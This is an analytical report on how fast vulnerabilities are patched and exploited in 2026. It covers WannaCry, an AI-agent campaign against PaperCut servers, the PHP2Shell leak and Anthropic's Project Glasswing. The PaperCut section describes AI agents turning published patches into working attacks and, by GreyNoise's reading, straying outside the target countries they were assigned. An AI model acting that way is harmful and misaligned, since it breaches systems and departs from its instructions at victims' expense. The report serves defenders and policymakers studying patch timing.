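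The Act requires manufacturers to offer updates, but it does not require owners to install them. Consumer products will generally have to install security updates automatically unless the user turns this off. The Act's introductory text makes an exception for professional equipment whose operation could be disrupted by an unexpected update, and supermarket freezer controllers probably qualify. The Act does not cover medical devices, which have their own EU rules.

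The Act will also take a long time to affect most devices in use. A controller sold in November 2027 and used for 15 years would stay outside the update duties until 2042. If an exclusive window opens in the next few years, most of the embedded devices that defenders examine will have no legal guarantee of a fix.

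## Two attacks after disclosure: WannaCry in 2017 and PaperCut in 2026

In May 2017 and August 2026, attackers broke into large numbers of machines through flaws that already had a fix. Owners of Windows computers had 59 days to install the patch before the WannaCry worm arrived. Users of PaperCut, a program that manages printing in schools and offices, had about four days before an attacker with hundreds of AI agents reached their servers. The two cases are close to a natural experiment, because the time between fix and attack differed without researchers having to change it. The comparison is loose, because the software, the owners and the attackers also differed.

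| Attack | Fix released | Attack seen | Days from fix to attack | Known extent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry | 14 March 2017 | 12 May 2017 | 59 | Over 200,000 computers |
| NotPetya (same flaw) | 14 March 2017 | 27 June 2017 | 105 | Companies in many countries, above all Ukraine |
| PaperCut, first attacks | 27–28 August 2026 | By 27 August 2026 | Below zero | Unknown number of servers |
| PaperCut, AI campaign | 27–28 August 2026 | 31 August 2026 | 3 to 4 | At least 440 servers |
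| PHP | 21 October 2026 | 17 October 2026 | −4 | 24 firewalls by 28 October |

### Who used the 59 days before WannaCry

The flaw was in the part of Windows that shares files between computers on a network. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had written an exploit for it, which somebody stole. According to press reports from May 2017, which relied largely on unnamed officials, the NSA privately warned Microsoft once it learned of the theft. Such a warning would explain how Microsoft could release a patch on 14 March, a month before a group called the Shadow Brokers published the exploit on 14 April.

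If the reports are right, Microsoft had a nearly exclusive window to fix the flaw, although the thieves also had the exploit. Owners then had 31 days to patch before the exploit became public and another 28 before WannaCry used it. Without the warning, Microsoft would probably have started work on 14 April. If an emergency fix had taken two weeks, owners would have had 14 days to install it instead of 59.

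WannaCry encrypted a computer's files, demanded a ransom and copied itself to other machines without anyone clicking on anything. The share of the world's Windows computers that had the patch by 12 May is uncertain. Better records exist for the English health service, which the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, examined in its *Investigation* (2017).

On 17 March, three days after the patch was released, NHS Digital, the health service's IT body, told organisations to install it and warned them again on 28 April. By the evening of Sunday 14 May, 3,486 family doctors' practices, or 44%, had installed it. IT suppliers had spent that weekend urgently patching practices, so the share on the morning of the attack was probably lower. More than half of the practices had therefore not installed the patch in the 59 days between its release and the attack.

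Most practices without the patch were lucky. WannaCry locked computers at 595 practices, at most about 14% of the unpatched ones. A security researcher found a "kill switch" in the worm on the first evening and used it to stop the worm from locking more machines. The attack also began on a Friday, and most practices close at weekends.

Hospitals fared worse. WannaCry affected at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts, the public bodies that run England's hospitals and some other health services. Digital Health's *NHS could have fended off Wannacry disruption says NAO report* gives 81, the auditors' October 2017 count, which they revised the following April. NHS England estimated that the health service cancelled about 19,500 appointments in a week, including at least 139 for patients with an urgent referral for possible cancer. Five trusts had to send some emergency patients to other hospitals. No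 organisation reported harm to a patient.

WannaCry locked computers at only 34 of the 80 trusts. The other 46 reported disruption but were not counted as infected. Some had shut down their email and other systems as a precaution because they had received no central advice, and others could not get records or test results from an infected trust whose systems they shared. Even a trust that had patched every machine in March could have been disrupted because other trusts had not.

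Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, for which a patch had been available since March. About 5% of the health service's equipment ran Windows XP, which Microsoft no longer supported. Some of this was medical equipment with XP built in, such as MRI scanners, which the hospitals could not update themselves. A head start would have helped the XP machines only if someone had also written a patch for them or disconnected them from the network. Microsoft released an XP patch immediately after the attack.

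The auditors found that larger trusts were more likely to be infected, but they found no clear link between infection and the quality of a trust's leadership. Of the 34 infected trusts, 23 had more staff than the median trust. Large trusts often had many versions of Windows left over from mergers, and they gave the worm more machines to spread to. Moody's data show the same effect of size.

The health department also could not tell which organisations had followed the two alerts. NHS Digital had inspected 88 trusts before the attack and none had passed, but it could not order them to fix anything. Officials could have set up a formal check at any time in the previous eight weeks, but they did so only on 12 May, within hours of the attack, when they asked every organisation to confirm by midnight that it had installed the patch.

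### NotPetya and the machines that stayed open

WannaCry made news worldwide, and owners then had another 46 days to patch before NotPetya exploited the same flaw on 27 June 2017. NotPetya looked like ransomware but mainly destroyed data. It first reached companies through a tampered update to a Ukrainian accounting program, then spread using both the flaw and passwords collected from infected computers. One unpatched machine could therefore let it into patched ones on the same network.

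This limits what we can learn from NotPetya about patching speed, because many victims may have patched most of their machines. The attack also complicates the case for software that updates itself, because companies that promptly installed the accounting program's updates were the first to be infected.

Some machines stayed vulnerable much longer. Between 15 May and mid-September 2017, the English health service identified 92 more organisations with computers that tried to contact WannaCry's kill-switch address. Security staff may have caused some of this traffic while investigating the worm, but some probably came from new infections that the kill switch made harmless. In August 2018, almost 17 months after the fix, a variant of WannaCry stopped production at factories of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC.

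### Whether the PaperCut flaws were zero-days

PaperCut is software that tracks what people print and charges them for it. Many schools and universities run it on their own servers, some of which can be reached from the internet. In late August 2026, attackers began combining two flaws in the software to take over such servers.

Help Net Security's *PaperCut NG/MF vulnerabilities exploited in zero-day attacks* (2026) and Rapid7's *PaperCut NG/MF Critical Zero-Day Exploited in the Wild* (2026) call the PaperCut flaws zero-days, while The Hacker News' *PaperCut Attacker Uses Hundreds of AI Agents to Compromise 440+ Instances* (2026) describes them as recently disclosed. The log in PaperCut's security bulletin (2026) settles the order of events. Its times are for eastern Australia, where the company is based.

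| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 August | PaperCut discloses that attackers are exploiting a flaw |
| 28 August, 02:10 | First emergency patch, for versions 25 and 26 |
| 28 August, 20:42 | Second emergency patch, which reaches version 24 at 22:08 |
| 31 August | The AI campaign begins |
| 1 September, 18:22 | Third emergency patch |
| 10 September, 14:00 | Fully tested releases replace the emergency patches |

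Both descriptions are correct, but they apply to different attacks. The flaws were zero-days for the first victims, since attackers were inside customers' systems before PaperCut had a patch. The company could reproduce the problem only after a university's security team shared the findings of its investigation. By the time of the AI campaign, the flaws were n-days that had been public for about four days, and a patch had been available for three or four.

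The attacker's own files, which the security firm Blackpoint Cyber found on an unprotected server, support this. According to the firm's report, *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, the work began on 31 August with a comparison of patched and unpatched versions of PaperCut. So the attacker relied on the patch to find out what was wrong with the old version.

The four days between the first patch and the campaign also included a weekend. In Europe and America, the patch appeared on a Thursday and the campaign began the following Monday, which was a public holiday in England. A school administrator there had one full working day to install the patch, and may not have been at work that day because English schools were still on summer break.

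Installing the first patch was not enough either. Rapid7 notes that it could be bypassed, and PaperCut released a second one the same day. The third blocked further routes that attackers were using and fixed two faults from the earlier patches, including one that had stopped some users from logging in. An administrator who patched at the first opportunity had to patch twice more within five days. Some of the 440 servers may have had one of the early patches, but GreyNoise, which counted them, gives no figure. Owners of version 23 or older got no patch and had to upgrade first.

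The emergency patches also kept the version number of the release they repaired, so PaperCut's built-in warning stayed on servers that already had the patch. An outside scan that relies on version numbers would also count those servers as unpatched and overstate the time-to-patch.

Owners could act faster by letting only trusted addresses reach the server. On 10 September, PaperCut reported that most customers had their server behind a firewall or on a patched version and that new break-ins had slowed considerably. It gave no numbers, and many of those servers may have been behind a firewall all along.

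### From an empty folder to 440 servers

*Agents Gone Wild* (September 2026), by GreyNoise, a firm that records attacks on decoy machines, gives the fullest account of the campaign. The operator, probably a Russian speaker, had been attacking other internet-facing products since at least early July. On 31 August they started a new project with an empty workspace, built a small test network with a vulnerable PaperCut server and had AI agents develop an attack against it. The first real victim followed in just under four hours. Two hours later, the operator had full control of a victim's network for the first time.

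Once the campaign was running at full scale, the attacker broke into at least 11 organisations in 26 seconds. GreyNoise counted at least 440 compromised servers and linked them to 395 named organisations in 48 countries. The United States had 98 of the servers and the United Kingdom had 59. Educational institutions had 204 of the servers, or 46%, which GreyNoise attributes to PaperCut's customer base rather than to any preference of the attacker.

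Breaking into a print server did not usually give the attacker control of the rest of the network. The attacker collected login details from 280 of the 440 servers, but GreyNoise saw full control of the network at only 12 organisations. At one high school in the United States, the attacker went from the print server to full control in seven minutes. Elsewhere the attacker left new victims alone for days, apparently through inattention rather than any technical obstacle, so a later attempt might have succeeded at more of these organisations.

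Blackpoint's findings give some idea of how many servers escaped. The attacker's broadest list held 4,107 internet addresses, and a run on 1 September covered 517 selected targets. The 440 servers are about a tenth of the longer list. Many of the other addresses may have belonged to servers that were patched or behind firewalls. But nobody knows how the attacker compiled the list, and some of the addresses may not have belonged to PaperCut servers.

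The operator had a list of 28 countries for the agents to avoid, including Russia and China, yet 20 of the servers in GreyNoise's count were in eight of those countries. GreyNoise sees this as agents deviating from their orders. But Blackpoint found that the operator changed the list during the campaign, with a late instruction to avoid Brazil, South Africa, Nigeria and Zimbabwe. Those four countries account for 16 of the 20 servers, so some of the break-ins may have come before the instruction.

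Nobody has established what the attacker wanted. A Blackpoint analyst told The Hacker News that the methods fit someone who breaks into networks to sell the access, but that the evidence does not yet confirm this.

### An AI-found flaw that leaked before the fix

Defenders can also lose their lead before they release a patch. Two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, had gone unrepaired for years. *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* (Riley, 2026) reports that in August 2026, an audit funded by OpenAI used an AI model to show that attackers could exploit the flaws in practice. PHP's maintainers prepared a coordinated release, but details leaked, and they published the fixes on 21 October.

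An attacker had already tried to exploit the flaws four days earlier, on 17 October, according to CJ Moses, a security chief at Amazon. One of the company's decoy machines recorded the attempt, which came from an address belonging to an anonymising service. More attempts followed in the hours before the release, and they varied enough for Amazon to suspect several attackers. It is unclear how any of them knew about the flaws. Someone could have leaked the details, or found the flaws independently.

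It is also unclear whether these early attempts would have worked on a real server. A dataset that counts attempts on decoys as exploitation would record a time-to-exploit of −4 days, while one that requires a confirmed break-in could record a positive number for the same flaws.

The release itself set off far more activity. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the release and millions by late that evening. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, notes that many servers run outdated versions of PHP. Still, the number of attempts was a poor guide to the harm. A firm that protects more than five million WordPress sites had found no confirmed break-in by the next day. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reports that the known damage by 28 October was 24 compromised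 firewalls in four countries and a breach of a network linked to the US government.

Amazon argues that owners should now measure patch times in hours. Patching within hours would have protected them from the millions of attempts after the release, but not from an attacker who had the details on 17 October.

The PHP case resembles a small exclusive window. Defenders used an AI audit in August to learn that old flaws were dangerous, between 51 and 81 days before the release, depending on the exact date. For nearly all of that time, ordinary owners did not know about the flaws and so could do nothing about them. A large programme would have to keep many such secrets at once. If each of 200 unreleased fixes had a 5% chance of leaking early, the programme could expect ten leaks.

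### Quiet fixes and urgent ones

Owners of PaperCut servers seem to have reacted much faster than English doctors' practices did in 2017. PaperCut reported that most of its customers were protected after two weeks, whereas at most 44% of the practices had the Windows patch after two months. Part of the difference is that a school usually has one main PaperCut server to patch, while a practice had to patch all its Windows computers.

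Knowledge of attacks when the fix came out probably affected patching too. PaperCut told its customers from the first day that attackers were breaking in, and CISA listed both flaws on 31 August, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *PaperCut security advisory (AV26-858)* (2026). By contrast, the public knew of no attacks when Microsoft released its patch in March 2017, and the NHS alert of 17 March was one of 39 that NHS Digital sent in three months. Most owners of the exposed French freezer controllers also waited for an attack before acting.

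Most patches from an exclusive window would be released as the Windows patch was, with a warning but no known victims. If owners treat these patches as routine, a window of several months may protect fewer machines than its length suggests. Governments could counter this by checking who has installed a fix, as English health officials did on the evening of 12 May.

### What AI changed

Attackers did not need AI to attack many machines quickly. WannaCry hit more than 450 times as many computers as the PaperCut campaign, using a program that followed fixed rules. But its makers had the advantage of a finished exploit from one of the world's best-funded spy agencies and a flaw that worked in much the same way on a huge number of similar machines.

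The PaperCut operator had neither. Blackpoint considers the saving in human effort AI's main contribution, since the attack used no new technique. The operator's agents read the advisories, wrote and tested the tools, and kept notes so that a later session could continue from where the last one stopped. After a run on 1 September, they sorted 291 failed attempts by cause so that the next version could handle each problem separately. The system could work on 200 targets at once and retry failures up to 100 times.

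If a skilled person needed half an hour to work out why an attack failed on one server, diagnosing 291 failures would take more than three and a half working weeks, and many owners would have patched by then. Ordinary scripts could already repeat an attack thousands of times, but someone had to rewrite them whenever a victim's system differed from the systems they were written for.

Amazon has seen another such case. Moses describes a Russian-speaking criminal who used several commercial AI services to get into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries, and cites it as an example of what even unsophisticated attackers can now do with AI.

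The time saved is harder to measure. WannaCry appeared 28 days after the exploit became public, and the PaperCut operator needed less than four hours, but these figures do not cover the same work. Nobody knows when WannaCry's makers started. The PaperCut operator started three or four days after the first patch. By then, other attackers had used the flaws and security firms had studied them, and the operator's agents searched for this research. A skilled human team might also have done the same work in a day.

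Still, owners had those four days mainly because the operator did not start sooner. At the same four-hour pace, an equally well-equipped attacker who began when the first patch came out might have reached the first victims that same Thursday evening, European time.

Even with AI, the attacker still needed neglected systems. In some networks, the attacker moved from the print server to full control through two flaws from 2021 that the victims had not patched. In at least one case, a web firewall stopped the attack. GreyNoise concludes that ordinary hardening still works against attackers with AI. Its count of 12 fully controlled networks among 395 organisations supports this, although the attacker did not try hard everywhere.

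Giving selected firms exclusive early access to the strongest model would not have prevented this campaign. The agents ran on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, almost five months after Anthropic had given such access to a much stronger one. Finding an unknown flaw may require the best model available, but by August 2026 a publicly available model could turn a published patch into an attack.

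## Project Glasswing and restricted access to a flaw-finding model

On 7 April 2026, through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from the public. This is the clearest real case of a period when only selected organisations could use such a model. About seven months later, a Chinese company released a model that anyone could download and that had strong hacking capabilities. By then, open-source projects had fixed 629 of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and nobody had published how many users had installed those fixes.

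### Who got the model

The first partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. Anthropic chose organisations whose code many others depend on, so that one repair would also protect people without access to the model. It kept the model from everyone else because, as it wrote in an update on 22 May, no AI company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse.

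On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries would join. They included suppliers of power, water and health care, which the first group had mostly lacked. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, presumably because a stolen copy of the model could end the defenders' head start early. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) reports a further programme with 11 firms to secure industrial systems. It started in October, six months after Glasswing's launch, which left little time for plants that can install patches only once or twice a year.

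Most partners used the model on their own code. Within a month they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. While testing the model, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two Firefox versions earlier. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Neither of Anthropic's two updates gives the total number of flaws that partners fixed.

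The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, stresses that independent firms checked the findings and judged most of them valid. But those firms reviewed flaws in open-source software, not the 10,000 flaws that partners found in their own software.

### From suspected flaw to fix

Anthropic also scans open-source software itself and publishes figures for each stage of the work. A scan produces candidates, which are crashes or suspected flaws that nobody has checked. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce the problem, rates its severity and writes a report for the project's maintainers. Anthropic sends unchecked reports directly to maintainers who ask for them.

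Anthropic also keeps a public ledger that lists a hash for each flaw it has reported or plans to report. A hash is a string of characters computed from the flaw's details. It reveals nothing about the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check that they match the hash.

The table combines the first version of Anthropic's dashboard, published in May, with the version updated on 2 November (Anthropic, 2026). The early September figures come from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), written for the security firm VulnCheck.

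| Stage | 22 May | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by an outside firm | 1,900 | not given | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | not given | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | not given | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | not given | 3,635 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Installed by users | no data | no data | no data |

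By November, outside firms had reviewed only 17% of the candidate vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) attributes this to a shortage of reviewers. On 8 October, Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidates, of which about 6,000 had been reviewed. By 2 November, it had almost 9,000 more candidates, but the firms had reviewed only about 400 more.

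Reports of confirmed flaws can be delayed too. The firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws by November, but only 1,862 had been reported to maintainers after such a review. Another 3,225 reports were sent without one. Maintainers already knew about some of the confirmed flaws, and Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report many of the others.

The number of flaws drops most steeply between report and fix. Maintainers had fixed 12% of the flaws reported to them by November, up from 6% in May. Between those dates they fixed about three flaws a day, while the number of reported flaws grew by about 21 a day. Reported flaws without a known fix therefore roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. At three a day, maintainers would need almost four years to clear that backlog, even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

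In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of fixes: it had sent the reports only recently, it could miss fixes that came without an advisory, and maintainers were overloaded. The first reason no longer applies to the early reports. By 2 November, maintainers had known about the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May for at least 164 days. Even if all 629 fixes were for flaws in that group, about 60% of the group would still lack a known fix. Some of those reports were duplicates or false alarms, so the share that still needs a fix is probably lower.

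### Why volunteers are a bottleneck

A maintainer who receives a report has to understand the flaw, work out whether an attacker could reach it, write a fix and check that it does not break other programs that use the code. In many open-source projects, one or two volunteers do all of this in their spare time.

According to Openwall (2026), which hosts a security mailing list, Anthropic had reported flaws in 281 projects by May and 680 by November, an average of 7.5 flaws per project. Anthropic said in its May update that a serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average. At that pace, a lone volunteer fixing 7.5 flaws one after another would need 15 weeks, longer than the 90 days that finders usually wait before publishing the details.

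The two-week average is probably too low because it leaves out flaws that hadn't been fixed. At the time, maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported. Verizon's patching median looks better than it is for the same reason.

Before Glasswing, maintainers were already sorting through many poor reports written with AI. Several told Anthropic they could not keep up, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Maintainers had acknowledged 91% of Anthropic's reports as of May but only 71% as of November, though some of the later reports may have been too recent to have been answered.

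Companies that repair their own code can work much faster. In the three weeks before the May update, Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker, publicly available model, to fix more than 2,100 flaws. That is about 100 a day, compared with three a day in the open-source projects. Anthropic says this is because these companies don't have to coordinate with volunteers. The comparison is loose, because Anthropic does not say how serious the 2,100 flaws were.

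Many partners use Mythos Preview to write fixes as well as find flaws. A generated fix saves a maintainer some work, but somebody who knows the project still has to decide whether it is right.

In October, Anthropic began sending the model's reports without human review to projects that sign up for its *OSS Scanner* (2026), because it is short of reviewers. Anthropic recommends the scanner only to projects that can already keep up with serious reports, since many others are overwhelmed.

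One early result was poor. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Stenberg had analysed 34 of them by early November. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities and six were minor ones. The other nine were still awaiting a decision, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Stenberg had therefore rejected 19 of the 25 reports he had decided on, or about three-quarters.

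This does not contradict Anthropic's claim that 94% of reviewed findings are real, since that figure covers only findings an outside firm has checked. The 94% also includes bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs the maintainer is unlikely to fix, so it is a better measure of the model's accuracy than of how useful the reports are to maintainers.

### What critics dispute

VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, has followed Glasswing more closely than most critics. It counts 217 fixes in Anthropic's ledger over seven months, only 15 of them since early September, and concludes that fixing has stalled. But the dashboard shows 629 fixes, 208 more than in September.

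Anthropic publishes a flaw's details in the ledger only after its disclosure period ends, normally about 45 days after the fix, so the ledger may lag. VulnCheck has traced 442 CVE numbers to Anthropic's findings, so the figure of 217 fixes also looks too low. VulnCheck's complaint about the record-keeping is still fair, because the two counts already differed by more than 200 in September and Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) doesn't reconcile them.

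VulnCheck also points to the more than 1,600 duplicates in the ledger as a sign that other people found the flaws while Anthropic was waiting to report them. However, Anthropic defines a duplicate as two of its own findings that turn out to be the same bug. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them, which is some evidence for VulnCheck's concern, but on a smaller scale.

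The duplicates do weaken the headline number. They make up 23% of the ledger, so the 37,966 candidates probably include many repeats as well.

Claude also seems to overrate the severity of the flaws it finds. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. The outside firms' ratings fell in between. In May, they confirmed that 62% of the flaws Claude had rated high or critical were that serious.

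VulnCheck knows of attacks on only two of the 442 flaws and sees this as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. The number is hard to interpret because a successful head start would also lead to few attacks. The rate of 0.45% is about twice what Google found for all flaws disclosed in 2026, but two cases are too few to show a real difference.

Security expert Bruce Schneier objected in June that maintainers had fixed almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026) also denies that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models. Anthropic says that publishing details before users have patched would put those users at risk.

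The test results in Anthropic's May update support Anthropic's view of the model's ability. The UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks, and the security firm XBOW called it a significant step up in attacking websites. But these tests measure the ability to attack more than the ability to find flaws, and by May many publicly available models could also find large numbers of flaws. Some of Glasswing's results may therefore come more from the effort of scanning so much code than from exclusive access to the model.

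### No figures for installation

No public evidence shows how many users have installed the fixes from Glasswing. The dashboard counts a flaw as fixed when the maintainers release a patch, and Anthropic warns that this does not guarantee wide installation. Mosk's study of the programme could not observe installation either.

The model Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a library of cryptography code that billions of devices use to protect their connections. The flaw made it possible to forge certificates, the digital documents that prove a website's identity. An attacker could have used a forged certificate to make a fake bank site look genuine to an affected device.

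The wolfSSL project has released a fix, but device manufacturers still have to deliver it to owners who may never have heard of wolfSSL. An external scan often does not show which version a device contains.

The nearest available figure comes from Windows Forum's *Microsoft’s 1,100-CVE Windows Update Exposes the Real Security Risk* (2026), which reports that fewer than half of a sample of company devices had installed a Microsoft update two weeks after its release. The figure is second-hand and not specific to fixes from Glasswing, but it is plausible because owners in Qualys' data took up to two weeks to close half of the cases on staff computers.

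### Microsoft's growing monthly updates

Microsoft releases most of its fixes on the second Tuesday of each month. A year ago it fixed about 100 flaws a month, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026). By November 2026 it had fixed more than 5,100 that year.

| Month in 2026 | Flaws fixed |
|---|---|
| April | 165–173 |
| May | 137 |
| June | about 200 |
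| July | 570–622 |
| August | probably 421 |
| September | 973 |
| October | 1,413 |
| November | 1,093 |

The counts differ slightly between sources, partly because some include fixes from earlier in the month. For April, CyberScoop's *Microsoft drops its second-largest monthly batch of defects on record* gives 165 and The Record gives 173. For July, The Next Web's *Microsoft’s record Patch Tuesday, and it says AI found the bugs* reports both 570 and Microsoft's count of 622. The June figure comes from Krebs on Security's *A record breaking Patch Tuesday* (2026) and the September figure from Cisco Talos' *Microsoft Patch Tuesday for September 2026* (2026).

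The August count is the least certain. gHale (2026), in *November’s Patch Tuesday Clears 64 Critical Vulnerabilities*, counts 1,095 flaws for November, and an earlier headline on the same site gives 421, apparently for August. Schneier (2026), in *Microsoft's Patching*, quotes a report of about 620 for August, though that may be the July figure. The count of 421 fits the yearly total better.

Microsoft fixed more flaws in October than in any whole year before 2026. Otto (2026) says the same of November in *Microsoft fixes over 1,000 vulnerabilities in November Patch Tuesday*, but Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed 1,261 flaws in 2020.

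A tenfold rise in fixes does not mean ten times as much work for users, because Windows updates are cumulative. An administrator installs one package whether it repairs 80 flaws or the 726 that Microsoft fixed in Windows in November. But a larger package changes more code for companies to test, and Krebs on Security reports that these large releases are putting extra strain on security teams.

Other vendors also fixed many flaws in November. Google fixed 213 in one Chrome release, Adobe fixed at least 110 across its products and Mozilla fixed almost 100 in Firefox.

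Few of these flaws are urgent. By October 2026, Microsoft had fixed more than 4,000 flaws that year, and CISA had added 26 Microsoft flaws to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. Satnam Narang of the security firm Tenable told CyberScoop (2026) that AI is creating "larger haystacks" without finding "more needles". Companies can use such figures to decide which patches to install first.

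AI probably accounts for most of the increase, but not from the start. Microsoft told CRN that April's release did not reflect a significant rise in AI-driven discoveries (*Microsoft Discloses ‘Monstrous’ Number Of Bugs As AI Discoveries Surge*). Microsoft credited one of that month's flaws to an Anthropic researcher who had used Claude. In May, Microsoft (2026) reported that it had found a greater share of the flaws itself than in previous months, many of them with AI. Its new scanning system, MDASH, found 16 of May's 137 flaws, or 12%, according to Security Boulevard's *Microsoft Patch Tuesday on Pace to Break Annual Vulnerability Record* (2026).

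By the autumn, Microsoft attributed the high volume of fixes to AI. About nine in ten of November's fixes were above the old rate of 100 a month. AI may not have found all of the extra flaws, since Microsoft could also have assigned more people to find and fix them.

Glasswing's share of the increase is harder to determine. Microsoft was a partner and had Mythos Preview from April, three months before the first big jump. However, Microsoft describes MDASH as a system of more than 100 AI agents that run on several models. The Stack's *Microsoft shatters Patch Tuesday record with nearly 1,000 fixes released* (2026) links the surge to models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, and outside researchers were also using AI.

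Schneier, who had criticised Glasswing in June, called the record number of fixes in September a good example of AI helping defenders more than attackers. That is a reasonable view of Microsoft's part of the work, but whether users are safer depends on how soon they install the updates.

Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, thinks attackers are already adapting. Only one of the flaws Microsoft fixed in November was under attack when the fixes came out. Like Google's researchers, Childs thinks AI makes it easier to work backwards from a patch than to find new flaws, at least in software whose source code is secret. Childs therefore expects fewer zero-day attacks but not less exploitation overall.

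### When the window closed

Forecasts of how long the window would last ranged from four months to a year. On 2 June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, expected open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to catch up in about six months. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months. The table also includes Ee and Kraprayoon's eight-month estimate. It counts Anthropic's forecast from 2 June and the others from the launch on 7 April.

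| Estimate by | Length | Implied end |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 4 to 7 months | August to November 2026 |
| Stamos | about 6 months | October 2026 |
| Ee and Kraprayoon | about 8 months | December 2026 |
| Anthropic | 6 to 12 months | December 2026 to June 2027 |

The estimates also differ in what they count as the end of the head start. A comparable model from another AI company ends Anthropic's lead but does not automatically help criminals, because the company can refuse dangerous requests and close accounts. Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, where no company can monitor them.

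By September, OpenAI also had a powerful model for cybersecurity work, and Anthropic's lead over its competitors had ended. In late August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and about 100 other organisations had warned in an open letter that time for patching was running out. Anthropic also released newer models, although the US government ordered it to suspend access to two of them, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under export controls. By November, the public could use a later version, Claude Fable 5.2.

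The most useful date for marking the end of defenders' head start over attackers is 4 November 2026, 211 days after Glasswing launched. On that day the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the training data to limit misuse, but the model still scored 81% on a hacking test, compared with 33% for its predecessor.

The date is approximate, because it is unclear from that score whether Kimi K3.1 Pro finds flaws as well as Mythos Preview does. If it is clearly weaker, defenders may still have part of their head start. Well-funded attackers, such as intelligence agencies, could also have secretly had a comparable model earlier. On current evidence, the estimates from Stamos and the UK AI Security Institute were closer than Anthropic's, whose range started after this date.

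Glasswing could only delay the use of a stronger model to find unreported flaws. Attackers could still use weaker models on published flaws, as the PaperCut attacker did.

Two days before the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro, 4,458 flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects had no known fix. No outside firm had reviewed 31,590 candidate flaws, including many that Anthropic had reported without a review. The projects' code is public, so an attacker with a good enough model can search it for the same flaws.

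## Shorter deadlines for vendors and government agencies

Project Zero, Google's flaw-hunting team, is cutting the time it gives vendors to fix a flaw from 90 days to 30. CISA is cutting the time US federal agencies have to install the most urgent fixes to three days. These cuts test Verizon's idea that patching has a "speed of light", which would mean deadlines cannot achieve much. Earlier, looser deadlines seem to have made both vendors and agencies faster.

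### Project Zero's fixed publication date

When Project Zero finds a flaw, it tells the vendor privately and sets a date for publishing the technical details. From 2021, vendors had 90 days to release a patch. If they met that deadline, the team published the details 30 days after the patch, so that users had time to install it. On 13 November 2026, Silvanovich announced a simpler rule called "Full 90". Project Zero now publishes 90 days after its report, whether or not a fix exists. The period will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028.

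The table shows how many days users have between the patch and the publication of the details under each rule. A negative number means the details come out before the patch.

| Patch released | Old rule | Full 90 | Full 60 | Full 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 20 | 30 | 70 | 40 | 10 |
| Day 47 | 30 | 43 | 13 | −17 |
| Day 90 | 30 | 0 | −30 | −60 |
| Day 100 | 20 | −10 | −40 | −70 |

Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* gives the example of a flaw patched on day 47. Its details would have come out on day 77 under the old rule, and now they come out on day 90. Until February, the new rule therefore gives users more time to install a patch before the details come out if their vendor is quick, and less if it is slow.

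In the invented example of the file-transfer program, the vendor released its patch 60 days after the report. The details would appear the same day under the 60-day rule, but under the 30-day rule attackers could read them on 8 February, a month before anyone could install the patch.

The old 30-day wait made sense only if a patch did not reveal the flaw. Now that attackers can work out the flaw from the patch almost immediately, Silvanovich thinks the wait gives users "a false sense of secrecy". Secrecy before the patch is also less useful, because attackers now find the same flaw more often.

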